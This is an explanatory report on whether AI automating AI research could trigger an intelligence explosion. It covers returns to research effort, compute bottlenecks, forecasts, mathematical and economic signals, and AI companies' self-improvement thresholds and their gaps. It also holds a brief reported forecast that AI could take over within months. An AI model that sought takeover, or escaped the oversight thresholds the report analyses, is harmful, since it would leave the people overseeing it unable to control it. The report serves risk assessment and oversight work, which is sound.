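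## Testing whether faster progress feeds on itself

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of AI research to keep rising. Even a company that knew exactly how much AI had sped up its research could not be sure this would happen. The pace might keep rising because each new model helps researchers more than the last one did, or it might stay at its new level for years.

### The returns parameter

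In a toy model from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), progress speeds up if each doubling of AI software efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they need 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they need 1.5 months and then a little over one, and if that pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

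The workforce doubles at every step, so progress speeds up only if the work needed for the next doubling of software efficiency grows by less than a factor of two. The returns parameter, r, measures this as the number of times software efficiency (S) doubles each time cumulative research effort (E) doubles. In suitable units, S = E^r.

With a fixed stock of chips and AI doing all the research, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers. Call this rate kS. The growth rate of E is then kS / E, and S grows r times as fast as E. Since E = S^(1/r),

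growth rate of S = r × kS / E = rk × S^(1 − 1/r).

When r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as software improves and doubling times get shorter. When r is below 1, the exponent is negative and doubling times get longer. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
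|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |

With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 4.6 years, and with r at 2, into about 20 months. No real process can do this, because some program must be the best possible one for a given stock of chips, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches it. Forethought sees no good reason why this limit should lie just above the first AI that can replace human researchers. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several lower ceilings that progress could reach first. For example, the available training data may lack information that some skills require, or today's kind of neural network may be far from the best design. An r above 1 therefore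 means that progress will speed up for a while, but we can't infer from it how far progress will go.

An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Suppose AI took over all the research and the first doubling then took a month. With r at 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. People might well call that an explosion, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

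### While people still do part of the work

The equation assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't yet true anywhere. To relax the assumption, suppose each doubling of S multiplies research effort by 2^e. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(e − 1/r), and doubling times shorten only if e × r is above 1.

If AI does everything and nothing else holds it back, e is 1. If AI barely helps, e is close to 0, and even a very high r can't produce an explosion. Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated that r for computing hardware has historically been around 7, far above the threshold. Yet the price of computing never fell at an explosive rate, because better chips helped their designers only a little.

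If r is 1.5, e has to exceed two-thirds, so each doubling of software efficiency has to raise research effort by at least 59 per cent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

### What researchers know about r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has accumulated. If software efficiency doubled four times while cumulative effort doubled three times, r was about 1.3. Forethought collects Epoch AI's estimates for several fields.

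| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Forethought raises these figures to account for gains they omit, such as new capabilities and refinements after the main training, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because the stock of chips would stop growing in a software explosion. Both adjustments rely heavily on judgement. More recently, Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

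These numbers suggest an explosion, but the data behind them are poor. A writer for Epoch AI found published estimates that the training compute needed for a given result falls each year by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 300. The writer's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. This uncertainty matters because r is proportional to the logarithm of the annual gain. An r of 1.4 calculated by assuming threefold annual progress would become 0.9 if the true figure were twofold, and 2.9 if it were tenfold.

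Some of the past gains might also disappear once the stock of chips stopped growing. One experiment compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a tiny training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If the trend continued up to the size of recent leading models, the transformer would need more than 20,000 times less compute. If that is right, the estimates of r count gains from chips as gains from research. But this is a very long extrapolation, because the largest experiments used about 100,000 times less compute than the leading models.

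Better data is the other complication. Companies can train a small model on the output of a large one, which may cut the small model's training compute by a factor of 30 or more. That counts as a huge efficiency gain, but someone has to train the large model first, so the method is much less useful for building a model better than the large one. Data could also contribute to an intelligence explosion. If AI can write its own practice problems and check the answers, it can improve its training data as fast as it improves algorithms, unless the best data has to come from human experts or slow real-world processes.

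Most of these studies measure the compute required to train a model, but the equation calls for the compute required to use one, since the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on it. The two requirements have probably fallen at similar rates, but that is also an assumption.

### Compute for experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the chips that run AI researchers and the chips they use for experiments as separate possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, data and training compute. If ten times as many AI researchers share the same chips for experiments, they won't make ten times as much progress.

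In the formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, e is only 0.55 if research compute is fixed, so r has to exceed 1.8 for progress to feed on itself. Only the very top of Ho and Whitfill's range is that high. If labour's exponent were one-third, r would have to exceed 3.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of researchers, and the threshold for r goes back to 1. This works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of the same ability. OpenAI did predict some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But the writer for Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train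 GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work at small scale and fail at large scale. Full-scale tests use as much compute as training the newest model, however efficient the software is, so a fixed stock of chips can never run more of them.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Using their basic model, they estimated σ above 1, which means the two are substitutes. When they used a second model that allowed for the growing size of leading AI systems, their estimate was below 1, which means labour and compute are complements.

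The next table shows why this disagreement matters and why it is hard to resolve. It gives research output, calculated from the CES formula with equal weights, when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 16 times | 1.9 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

When labour grows fourfold, the three columns are close enough that noisy company records could fit any of them. When it grows a hundredfold, which AI researchers could plausibly supply, the outcomes differ by a factor of 15. If σ is 0.5, output never exceeds 2, so cumulative effort eventually grows linearly and software doublings take longer and longer, whatever the value of r.

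### Experiments that could decide it

A company could test whether labour and compute are substitutes by giving some teams four times as many agents, some four times as many chips, and some both. If the two are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the extra agents should raise output by 60 per cent in teams with the usual chips and by 150 per cent in teams with extra chips. If they are substitutes, with σ at 2, the extra agents should raise output by 125 per cent with the usual chips and by only about 78 per cent with extra chips. Even if the measurements were rough, the direction of the difference would help distinguish the two cases.

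The writer for Epoch AI also wants larger ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one innovation at a time from a modern model and retrain it. Doing this at several model sizes would show how much of each gain depends on scale. Training old designs on new data, and new designs on old data, would separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. But the most useful tests are at the largest sizes, where a single test costs as much as a leading training run, so only a handful of companies could afford a series of them.

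### Training time, judgement and harder ideas

A new model can take months to train, and AI researchers have to keep using the old one until it is ready. Forethought argues that this would delay an explosion but probably not prevent it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If efficiency improves 30-fold, a two-month run could shrink to 20 days and still produce a model with ten times the effective compute. Agents could also improve the tools and instructions around a model without retraining it.

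*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that such savings can continue for long. Rewriting an agent's instructions takes seconds, but it is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the slower parts probably have a minimum duration. If each generation doubled efficiency, and the time per generation fell from six months to one month and no further, doubling times would shorten at first and then stay constant. That would end the explosion as defined here, though software efficiency would still be growing by a factor of about 4,000 a year.

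Research judgement is a different kind of bottleneck, because extra copies of an AI that chooses bad experiments don't help much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models two effects of better technology separately. Better technology lets each chip do more AI research, and it also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

How much research can speed up depends on how quickly that share shrinks. If it starts at a fifth and halves with each doubling of the technology, the limit on the speed-up rises from 5 to 10 to 20, and people never hold research back for long. If it falls by only 7 per cent each time, the limit is still about 6 after three doublings. The evidence on models' judgement is mixed. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed in November, while OpenAI's staff credited agents with key insights for GPT-6.2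 Astra.

The increasing difficulty of finding ideas is already included in r, so it isn't a separate bottleneck. But r may not include the possibility that this difficulty starts rising faster. In the past, every increase in computing power let researchers try methods that had been out of reach, so they kept finding easy gains. Forethought warns that a fixed stock of chips would end this. The sooner AI takes over research, the fewer easy ideas people will have used up, so the explosion would start with more room for improvement.

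### What compounding would mean now

METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace led several forecasters to ask what would happen if the gains compounded. Cotra concluded that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The equation gives a similar answer under generous assumptions. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, it doubles every 3.6 months, and with r at 2 the whole series of doublings takes about 12 months. But this calculation assumes AI already does all the research. Even with that assumption, the series takes nearly three years if r is 1.2.

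The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. All of them now expect this "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

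| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher | Does AI speed progress up further? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend staff's own reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | No |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | 2027 | Yes, it assumes a software explosion |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Yes |

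Three of these methods give dates in 2027 or 2028 even without any further feedback, so the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in those years would not prove that progress feeds on itself. METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecasts, so they would all change if its estimate turned out to be wrong.

The February date deserves particular caution. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an AI-driven acceleration as large as the 1.7 times the group now infers from METR's report. After such a miss, keeping only the runs that fit the new figure doesn't correct whatever else is wrong with the model. The group calls its explanation of the miss highly preliminary.

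We can learn little from the record so far about whether faster progress feeds on itself. The group's model uses an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 times for May 2026 and 1.7 times for November 2026. If AI's help has levelled off, the figure will still be 1.7 in November 2027. If it keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, it will be 2.7, and if it keeps growing by the same ratio, it will be 3.4. All three paths fit the May and November 2026 figures exactly, and those figures are rough estimates.

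### Forecasters who expect less

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI that is better than people at training models might still be worse than people at law or biology, where data is harder to collect and success is harder to check. On this view, a software explosion could happen and still stop well short of superintelligence. METR's report has no evidence on whether a software explosion would lead to superintelligence.

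Tadepalli also points out that if AI made every Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, as the largest claims about labour uplift imply, the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's survey about trading headcount for agents also asked about compute, and the median answer was 30 per cent. Tadepalli converts the survey's answers into an uplift of about 1.3. That is far below seven, though it probably understates AI's total effect because the survey's alternative was the older GPT-5.2 rather than no AI.

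The gap between companies provides another test. If the feedback loop is strong, the company with the best internal models should pull further ahead, because its research speeds up the most. Google DeepMind instead caught up on public benchmarks during the autumn. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI's help isn't yet decisive, but accepts that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind. Rivals can also copy ideas, which would narrow the gap even if each company's loop were strong.

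Other forecasts vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he still holds, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that current models' weak ability to learn limits their usefulness at work. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, sides with the sceptics. The Epoch AI writer leans against an explosion because compute bottlenecks seem strong, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at perhaps 15 per cent.

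Recent forecasting errors are a reason not to dismiss the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Nearly everyone had predicted too little, and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This is evidence that people tend to underestimate progress, but they could have made the same mistake if progress had been fast and steady.

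### Signs to watch

Successive doubling times for software efficiency are the most direct sign of whether faster progress feeds on itself. Doubling times for other measures can mislead. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that an agent's time horizon could rise to infinity simply because the agent had become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

A strong explosion would be easy to detect but would leave little time to respond. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the third takes only three, and all later doublings together take just seven more months. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling again takes six months, the third takes 4.8, and a modest measurement error could hide that speedup. But the later doublings would take more than three years in total, leaving time to collect better data.

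Even if doubling times have clearly been getting shorter, that can't prove the trend will continue, because r may fall or the training time may reach its minimum. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. If those times stopped falling, the acceleration would probably slow.

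Doubling times can also shorten because a company is buying more chips. To rule this out, the company could set aside a fixed cluster for a year and let each new generation of agents do research there. The agents would have to run on the same cluster, since otherwise the company could add more of them without appearing to use more compute. If improvements still kept arriving at shorter intervals, e × r would be above 1 at that scale. The company would then need to check that the improvements also worked in its largest models.

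The remaining input is people. A growing staff can sustain a feedback loop that would otherwise fade, like the one in which each improvement leads to only 0.9 of another. A company could also fix the number of people working with the fixed cluster. If their successive doublings took six months, then five, then four, neither new chips nor new staff could explain the speedup.

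## Looking for signs in science and the economy

A company could set aside a cluster of chips to test whether its agents make progress ever faster. Outsiders can't run that test, so they have to look for effects in the wider world, which should appear in a rough order. Mathematics should change early because a model can prove a theorem without a laboratory. Effects will take longer to appear in biology, which depends on experiments; in national productivity, which depends on businesses using the new systems; and in chip production, which depends on new factories.

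### Problems that people could not solve

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model completely solved 63 per cent of the 372, which is about 6 per cent of all the problems it tried.

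One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard method's is about as hard as finding the best one. Another proves that a computer with very little memory can't solve more problems by making random choices. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her.

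Results like these are much better evidence of capability than a rise in the number of papers, because weak papers also raise the count, while a problem is only solved if the proof is correct. The model can't have memorised answers that nobody had. A computer checked complete proofs for 42 per cent of the results, and only 21 per cent were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases.

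The results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each cost $100 to $1,000. The average one took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

### Strong mathematics without a feedback loop

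A model can excel at mathematics even if people designed every part of it. This model's theorems would look the same whether its ability came from the work of OpenAI's agents, the work of OpenAI's staff or extra chips.

The number of problems AI solves can jump without a sudden improvement in the models, just as the number of users can. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 open problems follows a bell curve, and a model solves every problem below its own level. If each new model is better than the last by the same 0.8 standard deviations, four successive models could solve 7, 68, 374 and 1,206 problems. The total rises more than 50-fold in the first two steps because the models are moving from the thin edge of the curve towards the middle, where most of the problems are.

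OpenAI's tally rose from just over 100 to 372 in fifteen days, but trying more problems would have raised it even without better models. Giving each new model the same unpublished sample of problems and the same compute would show how fast the models were improving, but not why.

The model did build on its own mathematics. One of its papers deals with a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release. When one result depends on others, a single mistake can spread. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the three withdrawn manuscripts shared one sign error, which invalidated an argument in the first and a construction that the other two used. Building on its own theorems also isn't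 the loop that matters for an intelligence explosion, because each theorem adds to mathematics without making the model any better.

Mathematics could speed up AI research if it reduced the amount of computing needed. In October OpenAI released an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, that beat a running time unbeaten since the 1960s. Aaronson gives the new running time for n numbers as about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion numbers, that saves less than one step in a trillion. In November OpenAI proved that about n × √(log n) steps are enough in a standard model of computation, as Andreas Maier reported in December. For a billion numbers, that would be less than a fifth as many steps if the overheads were the same, but they may be very different. Training a language model also consists mostly of a different operation, multiplying matrices.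 Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some once people understood the ideas.

### Solving and understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign that someone had found new insights. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying those insights until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce answers faster and faster while nobody does this work.

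The October release gives them some support. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from AI. But she also found a completely new kind of code in it and thought people had a lot to learn from it, so at least one of the solutions seems to contain new ideas.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered the medallists in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

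The medallists' objection is a good reason not to count 372 solved problems as 372 units of scientific progress. It is a weaker reason to doubt the results as evidence of what the model can do, and it matters even less for an intelligence explosion, since AI researchers could use a training method that no person understood. Counting how often later work uses the new methods could show whether science itself is speeding up, but that will take a few years.

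### A record that jumped and then stalled

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent families of solutions in fractions. Mathematicians took 18 years to raise the highest known rank from at least 28 to at least 29. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat that record within days in August 2026. Two Anthropic employees announced curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31, and by November others had found three curves of rank at least 32.

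All the new curves come from a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Kakaes, even though a chart of that record would look like the beginning of an explosion. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about 10 billion billion curves. The search has not just repeated Elkies's work, since Li has also found several new surfaces that are as good a source of high-rank curves as the one Elkies used. Nobody has made progress on the deeper question of whether ranks have an upper limit. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half-expected a new record every week, but that didn't happen.

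The record therefore fits a single speed-up. AI let people search far more curves with a known method, and they quickly found most of what the method could easily yield. This is only one problem, and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that AI can also find new constructions. Still, when a record falls several times in a few months, it is worth checking whether each new result makes the next one easier.

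### Nordhaus's tests

Economists have looked for a similar change in national statistics. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses "Singularity" for a point after which rapid progress in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether this happens depends on how well information can replace other goods and inputs. In a 2015 working paper of the same title, Nordhaus points out that information can't replace food, and that most production needs labour, energy and materials.

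The effect of growing information inputs on economic growth depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs is above or below 1. Suppose information inputs grow by 10 per cent a year, all other inputs stay constant, and information initially accounts for a third of all income. The economy's growth rate is then information's share of income times 10 per cent.

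| Elasticity of substitution | Growth at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 1.25 | 3.3% | 5.6% | 7.7% |

At 1.25, people replace other inputs with information as information gets cheaper, so the fast-growing part of the economy becomes larger. At 0.8, the slow-growing part comes to dominate, and further progress in information hardly matters. *Failed Singularity Model*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a fuller simulation by Nordhaus that also uses 1.25 and 10 per cent. Growth accelerated in that simulation too, even though the rate of innovation stayed constant. An economic Singularity could therefore happen without AI improving AI.

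Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with American data.

| Figure | Prediction as a Singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | What else could cause the predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Growth speeds up | Growth slowed | Recovery from a recession |
| Wages | Growth speeds up | Growth slowed | A shortage of workers |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose slowly | Weaker competition, which raises profits |
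| Price of investment goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | No acceleration | Cheaper imports |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rises rapidly | Did not rise | A recession that cuts output |
| Information's share of the capital stock | Rises towards 100% | Rose | A boom in data-centre construction |

In the model, wages rise even as capital's share of income grows, because the number of workers stays constant while capital becomes abundant, which makes each worker's contribution more valuable. With an elasticity of 1.25, wages grow at 80 per cent of the rate of output, so workers get a smaller share of an economy that is growing much faster.

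Four of the six predictions failed. The two that held were about shares, but capital's share of income was rising only modestly, as Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* explains. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near and probably would not come before 2100.

### The same tests in late 2026

Nordhaus's data predate today's AI, so the main tests are worth repeating. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so productivity growth has not sped up. The figure could understate AI's effect if employees are spending hours learning to use it, or if statisticians miss improvements in the quality of what people produce.

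Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November. The upward revision came partly from business investment driven by the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to output even if no AI ever does useful work there, so one quarter of strong growth may reflect companies' spending on AI rather than the work AI is doing.

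Labour's share of income has fallen, as Nordhaus's model predicts. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The other 50.4 per cent isn't all capital income, because it includes what self-employed people earn and taxes such as tariffs. Higher tariffs, or higher profits at a few large companies, could lower labour's share without AI replacing any workers. The speed of the fall also matters, because at half a percentage point a year the share would take about a century to reach zero.

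In Nordhaus's model, a fall in labour's share of income should come with faster growth in productivity and wages. If the share falls while productivity grows at its usual rate, that looks more like a shift of income from workers to owners of capital. Spending on AI chips should also raise information capital's share of the capital stock, but that spending reflects companies' expectation that AI will be profitable, which could be wrong.

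### Chips and power stations

Industrial data are more useful for detecting an explosion driven by faster chip design or factory construction. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. In 2023, the doubling time was under five months. Doubling times have therefore lengthened, whereas a chip-driven explosion would shorten them.

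The slowdown may have ordinary causes. Sixfold growth is much easier from a small base, and manufacturers can run short of factory space, electricity or credit. A chip-driven explosion would have to overcome these limits. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and customers buy 1.8 times as many, the computing power sold grows about 2.5-fold. If AI kept getting better at designing chips, the 1.4 should rise from year to year. In an industrial explosion, robots and AI would build chip plants faster and faster, so the 1.8 would rise too.

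Epoch AI also has a more dramatic-looking estimate, that total capacity to run AI agents, across all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. This was largely because of newer chips, and Epoch expects the growth to slow. New chips usually take years to design and manufacture, so engineers probably did most of the work on these chips before AI agents could help much.

The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Ordinary companies and construction crews can complete a project this large. In an industrial explosion, each such project would take less time than the last, and the supply of transformers, turbines and everything else needed would have to grow just as fast.

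None of this counts against a software explosion, which needs no new chips. Slower growth in the chip supply could make one easier to detect. If AI progress kept accelerating while the supply of computing power grew more slowly, better software would be the more likely cause.

### Why the economy would be late to show it

Suppose a software explosion begins inside a company in January, with an r of 2 and a first doubling that takes six months. The first five doublings take about 17 months, by which time the company's software is 32 times as efficient as it was in January. If other businesses need a year to adopt each new system, in month 17 they are still using software from month 5, before the first doubling was complete. Official productivity figures would take another month or two to appear, and the government would later revise them.

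The company's own work would barely affect national productivity figures. If a sector that produces 0.5 per cent of output suddenly produces twice as much with the same staff, output per hour across the economy rises by 0.5 per cent, which could easily be normal variation.

Sceptics can fairly reply that such delays should not explain a missing explosion forever. AI that did the work of thousands of excellent researchers would be worth a fortune, and its owner would have a strong incentive to sell it or use it to make other products. In the working paper, Nordhaus discusses Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but without greatly accelerating productivity. Nordhaus thinks that if computers could do all that, productivity probably would accelerate greatly.

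But in Nordhaus's own model, even a real explosion could have a limited economic effect. If information earns a third of income and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited information would raise total output by only half. With an elasticity of 0.8, output could grow about fivefold, which would be obvious. AI that could run robots might replace much of the labour that information can't replace today, which would raise the elasticity. So if no economic effect ever appeared, the strongest claims about an explosion would be hard to defend, but an explosion confined to software would still be possible.

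How strongly an economy without clear signs of an intelligence explosion counts against one depends mostly on when the explosion is supposed to have begun. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that an explosion is under way. Six months after its supposed start, they think such an economy is 90 per cent likely if the explosion is real and 95 per cent likely if it isn't, so their estimate should fall only to 29 per cent. After three years, they might think such an economy is only 10 per cent likely with an explosion and 90 per cent likely without one, so the same 30 per cent should fall to about 5 per cent. On these invented figures, ordinary productivity growth in late 2026 is weak evidence against an explosion that began that summer, but strong evidence against one that began in 2023.

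## Deciding when a threshold is met, and who can check

AI companies can't wait for national statistics before deciding whether their research has become dangerously fast. Some have therefore written rules that call for extra precautions once their AI-driven progress reaches a specified level.

### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments about dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI research. In March 2025, the company split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out had become difficult and more subjective than it would like.

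Later that month the company rewrote the policy, and the new threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of improvement, which is much harder to double. Under Cotra's square-root formula, and with software providing 60 per cent of normal progress, doubling researchers' productivity would make overall progress only about 1.25 times as fast.

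Anthropic calls its threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

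Whether progress has doubled depends heavily on the baseline. As a rough illustration, the best scores on Epoch's index rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Doubling the non-reasoning rate would require 12 points a year, which the industry passed when people invented a better training method, while doubling the reasoning rate would require 28.

The second condition is vaguer because it doesn't specify how much of the doubling AI has to cause. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. If that is right, AI is the main cause of the doubled pace, but AI alone multiplied the pace by only about 1.7.

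### What OpenAI's rule counts

In its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI warned of a system that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI set two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

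| Threshold | What counts | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, lower threshold | AI can replace an entry-level researcher | A large speed-up from AI that assists people without replacing them |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | AI that makes up for a shortage of chips or staff |
| OpenAI, 2025, High | AI helps as much as an extra engineer for each researcher | Whether the models improve any faster as a result |
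| OpenAI, 2025, Critical | AI is a superhuman researcher, or progress is five times as fast for months | A pace that has risen from two to three to four times the old one |

The gap in Anthropic's current rule could matter in a software intelligence explosion. Suppose a company can't get any more chips, and without AI its progress would fall to half the old pace. If AI doubles that reduced pace, progress returns to the old pace and an observer would see no acceleration.

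None of these thresholds requires the pace to keep rising. A company that settled permanently at five times its 2024 pace would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold without an intelligence explosion, and a company in the early part of an explosion might not meet it yet.

### A survey of sixteen people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's tests of autonomy for them to be much use. Even if all 16 people in a random sample say that a model can't do a researcher's job, up to 17 per cent of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a no.

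METR also had a more basic objection, that Anthropic's argument overlooked how AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR later found that the pace had doubled while people were still choosing the ideas, which supports this objection.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. If it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

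### Just below two

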